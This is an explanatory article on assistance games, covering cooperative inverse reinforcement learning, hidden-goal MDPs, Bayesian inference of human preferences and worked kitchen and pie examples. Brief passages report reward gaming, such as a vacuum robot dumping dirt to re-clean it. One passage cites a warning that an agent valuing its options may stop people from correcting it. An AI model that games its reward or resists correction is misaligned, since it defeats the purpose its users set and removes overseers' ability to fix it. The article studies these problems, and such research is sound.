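# Assistance games: models of an AI system that is uncertain about what people want

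## Choosing for someone whose preferences are uncertain

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two decision-makers, a human and an AI assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to infer it from what she does while already acting on her behalf. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use these models to study how a system should behave when nobody has correctly specified its objective.

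*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the difficulty of specifying the right objective to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. The paper also repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot can earn the most reward, without any malfunction, by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again indefinitely. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) separates such cases from ordinary engineering failures. Better computer vision makes a self-driving car safer, but a recommendation system that promotes extremist material because people click on it is already doing its stated job well, and a more capable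 version would do more damage.

In an assistance game, the assistant has a fixed objective, "maximise the human's reward", but is uncertain what that reward is. This differs from copying the human's desires. If someone makes coffee every morning, a household robot should learn that she wants coffee and bring her some, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

### Decision problems with and without hidden parts

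The basic model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the decision-maker sees the full state of the world *s* and takes an action *a*. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with transition probability T(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

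Algorithms usually find it by way of a quantity called Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. A computer can start from any guess at Q, apply the equation over and over until the numbers settle, and then choose the action with the highest Q in each state. MDPs are easy in the technical sense: the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

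In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker no longer sees the state. It receives an observation *o* with a probability O(o | s) that depends on the state, and a single observation rarely settles the matter, so a good policy has to draw on everything seen and done so far. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. The standard remedy is the belief, a probability distribution b(s) over the states the world might be in. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, the decision-maker computes

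b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

with the sum over the old states *s*, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. As Hadfield-Menell recounts, a classic theorem guarantees that an optimal policy needs nothing from the history except this belief. Even so, POMDPs are much harder than MDPs. With a limited number of steps they are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody has a fast method that works on all of them.

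Adding a second decision-maker makes the problem harder still. In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, several agents share one reward but see different things. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it so that each agent must act on its own local information alone. What one agent should do depends on what the others have seen, so in general no single belief summarises the situation for everyone. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues (2000) proved that the problem is NEXP-complete with two or more agents and a limited number of steps, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

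### The game

An assistance game has two agents, and the only thing one of them knows and the other does not is what the human wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still use essentially the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave ten years earlier. The game is a tuple

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩,

in which H marks the human and R the assistant (a robot, in much of this literature). A small kitchen serves as the illustration here. A cook wants a pie with one of two fillings, and her assistant does not know which.

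| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | what is on the counter, how far along the pie is |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | actions open to the human and to the assistant | she reaches for fruit; it rolls dough, adds a filling or waits |
| T | probability of the next state, given the state and both actions | dough and fruit become a pie |
| Θ | possible reward parameters θ | apple, cherry |
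| r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | shared reward, which depends on θ | 1 for a pie with the filling she wants, 0 for the other |
| P₀ | starting distribution over the state and θ | a bare counter, each filling equally likely |
| γ | discount factor | a late pie is worth less |

At the start of the game, the first state and θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays the same for the whole game. At every step both players see the state and each other's actions. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version the two act at the same time, while in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's the human moves first and the assistant responds. The assistant's policy πᴿ can use past states and actions, and the human's policy πᴴ can also use θ. The assistant earns the shared reward without seeing it. If it could see the rewards, it could often infer θ from them, which would remove much of the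 problem.

A pair of policies has an expected return,

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the sum runs over time steps and the average covers everything random, including θ. Two different questions can be asked about J. One takes the human's policy as given and looks for the assistant policy that makes J as large as possible. That policy is a best response. The other looks for the two policies that together make J as large as possible, and these form an optimal policy pair.

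An optimal pair of policies always consists of mutual best responses, but mutual best responses can do much worse than an optimal pair. Suppose the cook can raise her left or right hand before baking starts, without any effort, and gives no other sign of what she wants. If she raises her left hand for apple and her right for cherry, and the assistant reads the signals that way, she always gets the right pie, so their policies form an optimal pair. The reverse code works equally well. But an assistant built as the best response to one code will bake the wrong pie every time for a cook who uses the other. Now suppose she waves at random and the assistant ignores her. Half the pies are wrong, yet each policy is a best response to the other, because random waving carries no information and she gains nothing by waving differently if the assistant ignores her.

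Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best that human and assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. They add that computing it does not settle how a real assistant should act, since a real human may follow some other policy. A designer who has data on how people actually behave needs a best response to that behavior. Optimal pairs are more useful for finding out how much a team could gain if the human adapted as well. Fixing the human's policy leaves only one decision-maker, so finding a best response is a POMDP. Finding an optimal pair looks like a Dec-POMDP, although the structure of these games makes it easier than the general case.

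### Inferring a reward from behaviour

To compute a best response, the assistant needs a human model, an assumption about how the human acts for each possible θ. The same assumption lets it learn from her behaviour. Planning finds behaviour that suits a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function someone is pursuing from her behaviour.

A person's behaviour alone is never enough to identify her goal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits anything she might do, and many less trivial reward functions usually fit too. Hadfield-Menell contrasts this with learning the environment's transition probabilities, which enough data will reveal. No amount of data reveals a goal without an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Early IRL methods assumed that the person behaves optimally. Taken literally, this means that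 a single mistake permanently rules out her true preferences. It also excludes a person who deliberately works less efficiently to show the assistant something.

Most of the work on assistance games uses a softer assumption, the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)),

with the sum over all the actions a′ open to her. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action. With two options, only β times the difference in their values matters. If that product is 1 she picks the better option with probability 0.73, if it is 2 with probability 0.88, and if it is 4 with probability 0.98. Mistakes that cost little are therefore common and expensive ones are rare, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

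The formula has a long history in psychology and economics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it as the maximum-entropy distribution among all the ways of choosing that come within a given distance of the best reward on average, meaning the one that otherwise assumes least about the person. They also show that demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and spoken instructions can all count as Boltzmann-rational choices, provided one specifies the options the person was choosing between. Nobody observes the options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess about them can make the inference wrong.

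The kitchen is small enough to do the sum by hand. The assistant starts with even odds on apple and cherry, and its human model is that the cook reaches for the filling she wants with probability 0.88. She reaches for the apples. By Bayes' rule,

P(apple | one reach) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88.

She reaches for the apples again. The old posterior becomes the new prior, and

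P(apple | two reaches) = (0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) ≈ 0.98.

This is the POMDP belief update from above, with θ as the hidden part of the state and the human's action as the observation. Since θ never changes, the update needs no transition step. Each reach for the apples multiplies the odds on apple by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and each reach for the cherries divides them by the same amount, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

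The assistant's conclusion depends on its prior, the set of θ it considers possible, and its model of the human. Had it started out 90% sure of cherry, one reach for the apples would have raised its belief in apple only to 0.45, and it would still have bet on cherry. A filling with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however often she reaches for it. Now suppose the cook is distracted and picks the filling she wants only 60% of the time. Two reaches for the apples then justify a belief in apple of about 0.69, but an assistant that assumes she picks correctly 88% of the time will still arrive at 0.98. Errors in any of these three inputs are called misspecification.

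Even the way the modeller counts actions affects the result. If the modeller lists two equally good ways of reaching for the apples and only one of reaching for the cherries, the Boltzmann formula treats them as three separate options, and the first reach for the apples yields 0.81 instead of 0.88, although the cook has done nothing different. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem in their experiments by merging actions with equivalent effects before applying the formula.

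If the cook had left the house and no more evidence could arrive, the uncertainty in the assistant's belief of 0.88 would hardly matter. The assistant could average the reward over its belief and solve an MDP with that average as the reward function. When she is still in the room, averaging in advance goes wrong, because a plan that waits for her next move, or prompts one, can be better than any plan fixed now.

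### Where the models came from

The single-agent version came first. In 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues introduced an "assistant POMDP", in which the hidden state is the goal of the person the system is helping. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), a longer article with the same title, calls the model a hidden-goal MDP. The assistant sees the world and the person's actions but not her goal. The person's policy is a fixed part of the problem and "need not be optimal in any sense".

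In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player who chooses her own policy, which can give her a reason to teach. They named the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The name "assistance game" came into use later, and writers define it differently. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat CIRL as the original name for assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, count hidden-goal MDPs as an early form too. For Hadfield-Menell, CIRL is the base case of a wider family, with a single human who knows exactly what she wants and never changes her mind. The wider sense of "assistance game" is more useful here because several later variants drop one or other of those conditions.

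Shah and colleagues connected the two lines of work in 2020. They showed that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is the same as solving a POMDP with one decision-maker. Laidlaw and colleagues, who build on this result, call this problem an assistance POMDP.

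## A human with a fixed policy: assistance as a single-agent problem

Suppose the human follows a fixed policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and the assistant knows it. The game then becomes a POMDP, as Rohin Shah, lead author of the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, explained on the podcast TalkRL. The reward parameters θ become a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. The human becomes part of the environment, so the rules for how the world changes include her behaviour and depend on θ. Shah did not claim that the models were new. The paper aimed to explain what made them attractive.

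### Turning the game into a POMDP

This construction uses the version of the game in which both players act at the same time. Each state of the single-agent problem is a pair (*s*, θ), and the initial state is drawn from the same distribution P₀ as before. The assistant sees *s* but not θ. Because the human's policy is fixed, the only actions left to choose are the assistant's, aᴿ.

Next come the transitions. In the game, the next state depends on both players' actions. In the new problem the human's action is a random event with known probabilities, so the modeller averages over it:

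P(s′, θ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where the sum runs over her actions aᴴ. Since θ never changes, transitions to any other θ have probability zero. The reward gets the same treatment:

r̄(s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

In the kitchen, suppose the cook puts the fruit she wants on the counter with probability 0.88 and the other fruit with probability 0.12. The probability that the next state contains apples is then 0.88 from the hidden state (bare counter, apple) and 0.12 from (bare counter, cherry). The assistant can treat the cook much as it treats the oven, as a part of the environment that responds in a partly predictable way.

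What remains is the observation. After each step the assistant sees what the human did and what state the world is in now, and the probability of this pair is

P(aᴴ, s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

(The textbook definition of a POMDP lets an observation depend only on the current state. To meet it to the letter, one records the human's latest action in the state as well. Nothing else changes.)

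The assistant needs a belief only over θ, since it can see the rest of the state. Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) b(θ).

The factor T is the same for every θ, so it drops out when the assistant rescales the numbers to add up to one:

b′(θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′) b(θ′),

with the sum over all θ′. All the evidence about θ therefore comes from how differently she would act if she wanted different things. Once the assistant has seen her action, the world's response to it adds nothing.

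Sometimes the assistant sees only the result of the human's action, such as apples on the counter, and not the action itself. For this case, Fern and colleagues replace πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) in the update with its average over the actions that could have led to the new state, weighting each action by its probability of leading there. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version of the game, the human moves first, and the assistant uses her current action to update its belief before choosing its own. Her action is then part of the visible state, so the reward doesn't need to be averaged over her possible actions.

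### Why both problems give the same return

An assistant policy πᴿ chooses actions on the basis of the visible history hₜ, which contains all states and actions so far. Any such policy can run in the game or in the POMDP. In the game, the probability of a particular θ together with a particular sequence of states and actions is

P₀(s₀, θ) × Π πᴴ(aₜᴴ | sₜ, θ) πᴿ(aₜᴿ | hₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ),

where the product runs over time steps. In the POMDP, chance first draws (s₀, θ) from P₀. At each step the assistant acts with probability πᴿ(aₜᴿ | hₜ), and the environment then produces her action and the next state with probability πᴴ × T. Multiplying these together gives the same product. The factor πᴴ has moved from the second player to the environment, but its value is the same, so every possible course of events is exactly as likely as before.

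The rewards also agree on average. Given the state, θ and the history, the two players choose independently of each other, so averaging r over her action gives r̄. Hence

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r̄(sₜ, θ, aₜᴿ) ]

for every assistant policy, good or bad. The policy that maximises the right-hand side is an optimal policy for the POMDP, and the one that maximises the left-hand side is a best response to πᴴ, so they are the same policy. An approximate solution carries over too: a policy that falls 5% short of the optimum in the POMDP falls 5% short of the best response in the game.

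Each human policy produces its own POMDP, with its own transitions and rewards. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) restates Shah and colleagues' definition, in which the problem to be solved is always a game paired with a human policy. If the actual person follows a different policy, the calculation still yields a best response to the assumed policy rather than to the person's own.

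### When her choices depend on the past

So far the human's choice has depended only on the current state and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues compared models of people building houses in the video game Minecraft and found that a model that saw the history predicted their actions better than one that saw only the current state. They suggest that people's behaviour depends on the past, and that a history-based model can infer how skilled a particular person is.

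The remedy is to add whatever else she bases her choice on, written *m*, to the state. Her policy becomes πᴴ(aᴴ | s, m, θ), the state becomes (s, m, θ), and the model needs a rule for how *m* changes from one step to the next. If the assistant can work out *m*, as it can when *m* is its own last three actions, then θ is still the only hidden part of the state. In the extreme case *m* is the entire visible history, so the reduction works for any fixed policy that uses only the visible history and θ, although the state may then grow with every step.

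Matters get harder when *m* is private. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who acts sensibly on what she remembers, but whose memories decay. In their model θ stands for the limits of her memory, where an assistance game would have her preferences. The assistant has to infer jointly how forgetful she is and what she currently believes she has seen:

b′(m′, θ) ∝ Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, m, θ) P(m′ | m, θ, new events) b(m, θ),

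with the sum over her possible earlier memories *m*. The cost of doing this exactly grows faster than exponentially with time. Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a set of guesses about θ, each of which carries its own set of guesses about the contents of her memory, and they reweight all of them after every action. In a simulated maze, the method recovered the true memory limit from fewer than 100 observed steps. The users were simulated as well, and the method knew in advance what kind of forgetting to look for.

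A person who is still learning poses the same problem. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a project of this type, in which the hidden variable is everything the human has come to believe from her own observations. That is much larger than a short list of reward parameters. The author quickly got simulated humans working but got stuck on computing the robot's best policy.

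Her policy can depend on the assistant's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that an optimal human will generally take that belief into account, and that she can compute it because both players know the prior and have seen the same events. They also note that how the belief changes depends on her whole policy as well as on the action she takes, which is why the same two reaches were weaker evidence when they came from a distracted cook. As long as πᴴ is fixed, this causes no trouble, because the belief becomes one more visible quantity that she reacts to.

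### What an optimal assistant does

A POMDP becomes an MDP once the decision-maker treats its belief as part of the state. Here that gives

V(s, b) = max Σ b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) [ r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V(s′, b′) ].

The maximum is over the assistant's action aᴿ, the first sum is over θ and aᴴ, and the second is over the next state s′. The belief after seeing aᴴ is b′. An optimal policy therefore needs only the state and the belief. Suppose the cook reaches for apples, then cherries, then apples again. If the counter looks the same, the assistant should do what it would have done after a single reach for the apples, because both histories leave it with a belief of 0.88.

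In the equation, a better belief counts only through V(s′, b′), the reward the assistant can go on to earn with it, and there is no separate bonus for certainty. On TalkRL, Shah called learning about θ instrumental, meaning that the assistant does it when it predicts that knowing more will help it serve the human later.

The kitchen example shows how this limits how much the assistant chooses to learn. Suppose the assistant can either add a filling now, which ends the task, or wait and watch the cook reach for fruit once more. The right filling is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and γ is 0.9. At even odds, acting at once is worth 0.5. Waiting for one reach and then following it is worth 0.9 × 0.88 ≈ 0.79, so the assistant waits. If she reaches for the apples, adding apples now is worth 0.88, while waiting again and then doing whatever is best is worth only about 0.85. The assistant therefore adds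 apples, although it still has a 12% chance of being wrong and could easily learn more.

Watching one more reach would not help on its own, even if delay didn't reduce the reward. If the human reaches for the apple, the assistant does what it would have done anyway, and if the human reaches for the cherry, the two are equally likely again. Waiting helps only if the assistant is prepared to watch for longer. A more patient assistant, with γ at 0.99, keeps watching because waiting is then worth about 0.97, more than acting now.

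Turner and colleagues study a case in which the assistant can do nothing to speed up its learning. The human stays silent and then, at a random moment, announces the complete reward function. An empty restaurant is in this position before the first customer orders. If the announcement has the same probability *p* of arriving at every step, the hard problem of acting under uncertainty collapses into an ordinary MDP. Until the announcement, the assistant should act as if its reward in each state were

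(1 − p) E[r(s; θ)] + p E[V*(s; θ)],

with discount factor (1 − p)γ, where V*(s; θ) is what it could earn from *s* onwards if it knew θ. With probability 1 − p it hears nothing, collects the average reward and carries on. With probability *p* it learns the truth and makes the best of wherever it is. A good assistant therefore balances likely rewards against keeping its options open, which might mean leaving the last cherries in the fridge.

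The result depends on πᴴ being defined so that nothing the assistant does affects when the human makes the announcement. The assistant therefore has no opportunity in this model to stop the human from speaking. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that values its own options may try to prevent people from correcting it.

More generally, the assistant can anticipate reactions that πᴴ already contains, but not a change in πᴴ itself. The human can react to what the assistant does, as long as she responds only to its effect on the state. If πᴴ has the cook move a bowl back whenever the robot puts it in the wrong place, the assistant can plan around that, and may even move a bowl to see what she does. But an assistant built for the cook who waves at random will go on ignoring her hands, even if she notices it watching and starts to raise the left one for apple.

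If a modeller expects people to adapt to the assistant, the model of the human has to include that adaptation. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes how Nikolaidis and colleagues did this for human-robot teams. They put a model of a person with limited memory, who adjusts to the robot, inside a POMDP, and the team performed better than when only one side adapted. The alternative is to choose the human's policy together with the assistant's, as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does.

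### The hidden-goal MDP

Written out in full, the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues is a tuple

⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩,

with world states S, a finite set of goals G, user actions A, assistant actions A′, transitions T, a reward R, the user's policy π, and starting distributions I_S and I_G over states and goals. The goal *g* plays the part of θ. User and assistant take turns, the assistant can choose to do nothing, and an episode lasts for a limited number of steps. The user's policy depends on the current state and her goal, and Fern and colleagues say openly that they assume a user who is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs.

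If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which each of its actions is followed by the user's predictable response. A hidden-goal MDP is thus a collection of |G| such MDPs, one for each goal. The assistant is in one of them for the whole episode and is never told which. This looks far simpler than a general POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state can change at every step.

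In the worst case, a hidden-goal MDP is no easier to solve than a general POMDP. Fern and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether some assistant policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general. Removing all randomness from the world lowers the difficulty to NP-complete for ordinary POMDPs, but the problem stays PSPACE-complete for hidden-goal MDPs because the user's policy can still be random.

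The proof turns a logical formula into an assistance task. The formula's variables alternate between "for all" and "there exists", and deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Each clause of the formula is a possible goal, and the user secretly picks one. She sets the "for all" variables by flipping coins, the assistant sets the "there exists" variables, and the reward is 1 if her clause is true. The assistant can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true, so a fast method for solving all hidden-goal MDPs would also decide all these formulas quickly.

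In this proof, nothing the user does gives the assistant useful information about her goal until the episode is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological and look for a restricted model that fits ordinary assistance better.

### Helper actions and a short-sighted rule

In their "helper action" MDP, every user action has a matching helper action. Before each of the user's moves, the assistant offers one helper action, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. In each state, the user considers a certain set of actions acceptable for her goal. If the offer matches one of these, she accepts it and the assistant receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, she takes an acceptable action of her own and the assistant receives nothing. The model therefore rules out users who behave arbitrarily badly, users who ignore good help, and help that does damage.

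Even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete when the world is random. Further restrictions bring the difficulty down:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| POMDP, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP without randomness in the world | NP-complete |
| Hidden-goal MDP, even without randomness in the world | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, no randomness in the world, at most a constant number of acceptable actions: fewest rejected offers in the worst case | NP-complete |
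| The same with one acceptable action per state and goal | polynomial time |

A simple rule nevertheless comes with a guarantee. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that the user's behaviour has not yet ruled out. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which she would accept it, and it makes the offer with the highest total. The rule is myopic because it considers only the next offer and never plans ahead to gain information. An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so the rule's regret, the reward it loses compared with that assistant, is the number of rejected offers.

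Fern and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

expected rejections ≤ −Σ I_G(g) log₂ I_G(g).

The proof shows that each rejection removes at least half of the probability still on the list. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, her refusal rules them all out, so at most half remains. If the offer suited goals with less than half, the action she took instead also suits goals with less than half, because the assistant picked the offer with the highest total. Only goals that her action suits can stay on the list, so less than half remains. After *n* rejections the list therefore holds a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Her true goal *g* is always on it, so I_G(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, or n ≤ −log₂ I_G(g). Averaging over the goals shows that the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy.

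With ten equally likely goals, the bound is 3.3 rejected offers per episode, regardless of the episode's length. If one goal has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine share the rest, the bound falls to about 0.8. No rule can do much better in general. Fern and colleagues constructed a case in which every policy has an expected regret of at least half the logarithm of the number of goals, by arranging the goals in a tree where each step is equally likely to go either way. They did not close the gap between the two bounds. When the user has only one acceptable action for each state and goal, the myopic rule is optimal, because her next move is the same whatever the assistant offers and the assistant therefore learns the same amount from any offer.

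They also showed that if the assistant uses some other distribution in place of I_G, the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For example, if an assistant puts 90% on one goal when all ten are equally likely, its bound rises from 3.3 rejections to 5.9. An assistant that knows nothing about the goals can assume they are all equally likely, and will then have at most log₂|G| rejections in any episode.

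The theorem gives no such protection against a wrong human model. It assumes that the user never takes an action outside the acceptable set. As in early IRL, one mistake can permanently rule out her true goal, and the halving argument then no longer bounds how often the assistant will fail.

### From the theory to a working assistant

For practical use, Fern and colleagues replaced the list with a full belief over goals, updated by Bayes' rule after every user action. They started from a Boltzmann-rational model of the user and adjusted it as they collected data on what she actually did. To choose an action, the assistant first solves the MDP for each goal separately. This gives Q_g(s, a), the value of action *a* if the goal is *g*. It then picks the action with the highest average,

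H(s, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(s, a).

The average is quick to compute, but it assumes that uncertainty about the goal will vanish after the next step. In the kitchen with γ at 0.9, the assistant values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to know the filling one step later. After one reach for the apples, it values acting at only 0.88, so it waits, although the exact solution was to bake. It would also never ask the cook a question if asking reduced the reward even slightly, because it expects to learn the answer without asking. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that the method puts no value on gathering information. They argue that this often does little harm, because a user pursuing a goal soon reveals it anyway.

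*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* credits Javdani and colleagues with a related approach for robots that share control with a person. They too treated the person's goal as the hidden state, and they used an approximation called hindsight optimization to let the robot help while it was still unsure of the goal.

A second version of Fern and colleagues' method estimates each value by simulating the assistant taking one action and the user then finishing the task alone. Both versions can also estimate values at the end of a search that looks a few steps ahead, and this search does take future learning into account.

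### Tests in three domains

Fern and colleagues tested the assistant with twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University in two game-like environments. They compared the number of actions the students needed with its help to the calculated minimum needed without it. The reported savings are therefore conservative, since real people working alone would have taken some unnecessary actions.

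In the first environment, a student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold. Each square had four doors, which she could pass through only when they were open. The assistant could open one door before each of her moves. With the simulation-based method, students needed 339 actions instead of 750, an average saving of 55%. With the simple average over goals, they needed 435 instead of 882, a saving of 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It could not have saved more because the student always opened the first door herself. Some students kept to a favourite route whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. The assistant saved about half the actions even when students did not take the shortest route.

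The second environment was a kitchen with eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could do everything the student could except pour ingredients, which was irreversible, or put them back on the shelf. Unlike in the door game, a wrong action could get in the student's way. The simulation-based method reduced the total from 3,188 actions to 1,175, an average saving of 64%, and the simple average reduced it from 3,175 to 1,458, a saving of 54%. The simple average tended to do nothing until it was nearly certain of the recipe, as one would expect, because it assumes that the recipe will be known at the next step. The simulation-based method assumes that the student has to finish alone after the assistant's next action, so it gives waiting a lower value.

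Looking further ahead brought modest gains. Fern and colleagues tested this on simulated users modelled on the students' recorded actions. In the door game, the deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen it made almost no difference. These conditions favoured the search, because it planned with the same model that generated the users' behaviour.

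The third domain was a real tool that predicts which folder a computer user wants when she opens or saves a file. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 logged requests over 226 folders, with a simulated user who accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened her path and otherwise navigated perfectly. With an existing predictor, which made its suggestions once and considered only folders she had used before and the folders above them, she needed 1.37 clicks per request. Revising the suggestions after every click and considering all the folders cut this by about 10%, to 1.23. The standard Windows dialogue required 2.6 clicks, so the older predictor had already achieved most of the improvement. The replay could not measure how real users would respond to a list of suggestions that changes after every click.

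## Asking and acting in one plan: the pie example

In Fern and colleagues' door game, the assistant opened doors while several goals were still possible. A more obvious design, called reward learning, would first find out what the person wants and then do it. Shah and colleagues compared reward learning with assistance in their 2020 paper.

On TalkRL, Shah described a reward learner as two modules, one that works out what the human wants and another that acts on that conclusion. An assistive system does both jobs in a single module, by treating θ as a hidden part of the state and planning under uncertainty about it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the aim of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in much the same way, as finding a policy that helps the human properly rather than learning the correct reward and then optimising it.

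A reward learner can also be uncertain about θ. Its first module can pass on a probability distribution over reward functions, and its second can maximise either the expected reward under that distribution or the worst-case reward. Any advantage of assistance must therefore come from something other than uncertainty about θ.

### Three ways to bake a pie

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but she is at the office and the robot cannot reach her. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then add it.

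The following numbers are invented for illustration. The three fillings are equally likely. The right pie earns a reward of 10, a wrong one earns 0, and asking carries a penalty of 1. Making the crust takes one step, and adding the filling takes another and finishes the pie. Each step of delay multiplies rewards and penalties by 0.9, and Alice can answer from the second step onwards.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Expected return |
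|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | crust | random filling | | | 0.9 × 10/3 = 3.0 |
| Ask before baking | wait | ask | crust | right filling | 0.9³ × 10 − 0.9 = 6.39 |
| Make the crust, then ask | crust | ask | right filling | | 0.9² × 10 − 0.9 = 7.2 |

A reward learner can follow either of the first two plans. If its learning module has to finish before Alice comes home, the robot guesses the filling. If the module can wait for her, the robot makes nothing until she arrives. In the third plan, the robot makes the crust first because it expects to learn the filling later. A reward learner can't follow this plan because the question comes in the middle of the baking.

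Most of the improvement in this example comes from asking a question, which raises the value from 3.0 to 6.39. A reward learner can do that too. Combining learning and acting in one plan adds another 0.81, about a fifth of the total gain. That share depends on how much useful work the robot can do before it gets an answer. If Alice could answer from the first step, asking first would be worth 7.1, almost as much as the best plan. But if the crust took five steps and Alice came home just as it was ready, guessing would be worth 1.97, waiting to ask 2.55, and making the crust first 4.72. Combining learning and acting would then account for about four fifths of the gain.

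### When learning first loses nothing

Shah and colleagues found that reward learning is equivalent to assistance that is both two-phase and communicative, so it is good enough for those problems. In a two-phase problem, the robot first interacts with the human to learn about θ, then acts without being able to ask anything more. Turner and colleagues, who follow Shah and colleagues' definitions, call a game communicative if the human's actions do not affect how the world changes, which means they only give the robot information.

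These conditions are enough. Once the second phase begins, the robot's belief b(θ) never changes, so the robot can do no better than solve an ordinary MDP whose reward is the average Σ b(θ) r(s, a; θ), like the assistant whose cook has left the house. A separate planner that receives *b* can solve that MDP as well as an integrated one could. It needs no other information about the first phase, because the human did no work in it.

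Conversely, one can write a reward-learning problem as an assistance game in which questions and answers come before physical actions. The match is between the best solutions to the two problems, so the reward learner has to choose its questions by how much the answers will help with the later task.

The pie problem is communicative because Alice only answers a question, but its best plan is not two-phase. The earlier kitchen example meets neither condition. It is not communicative because when the cook reaches for apples, she both reveals what she wants and puts apples on the counter.

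### Why taking turns does not close the gap

An obvious fix is to alternate the two modules, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on. Shah and colleagues call this interactive reward learning. Shah said they had mostly made up the setting because people kept suggesting it and they wanted to show why it fails.

In the pie example, alternating between the learning and acting modules can succeed by luck. Suppose each turn is one step and the acting module goes first. It makes a crust, since every pie needs one. Then the learning module asks Alice, and the acting module adds the right filling. The robot earns the full 7.2.

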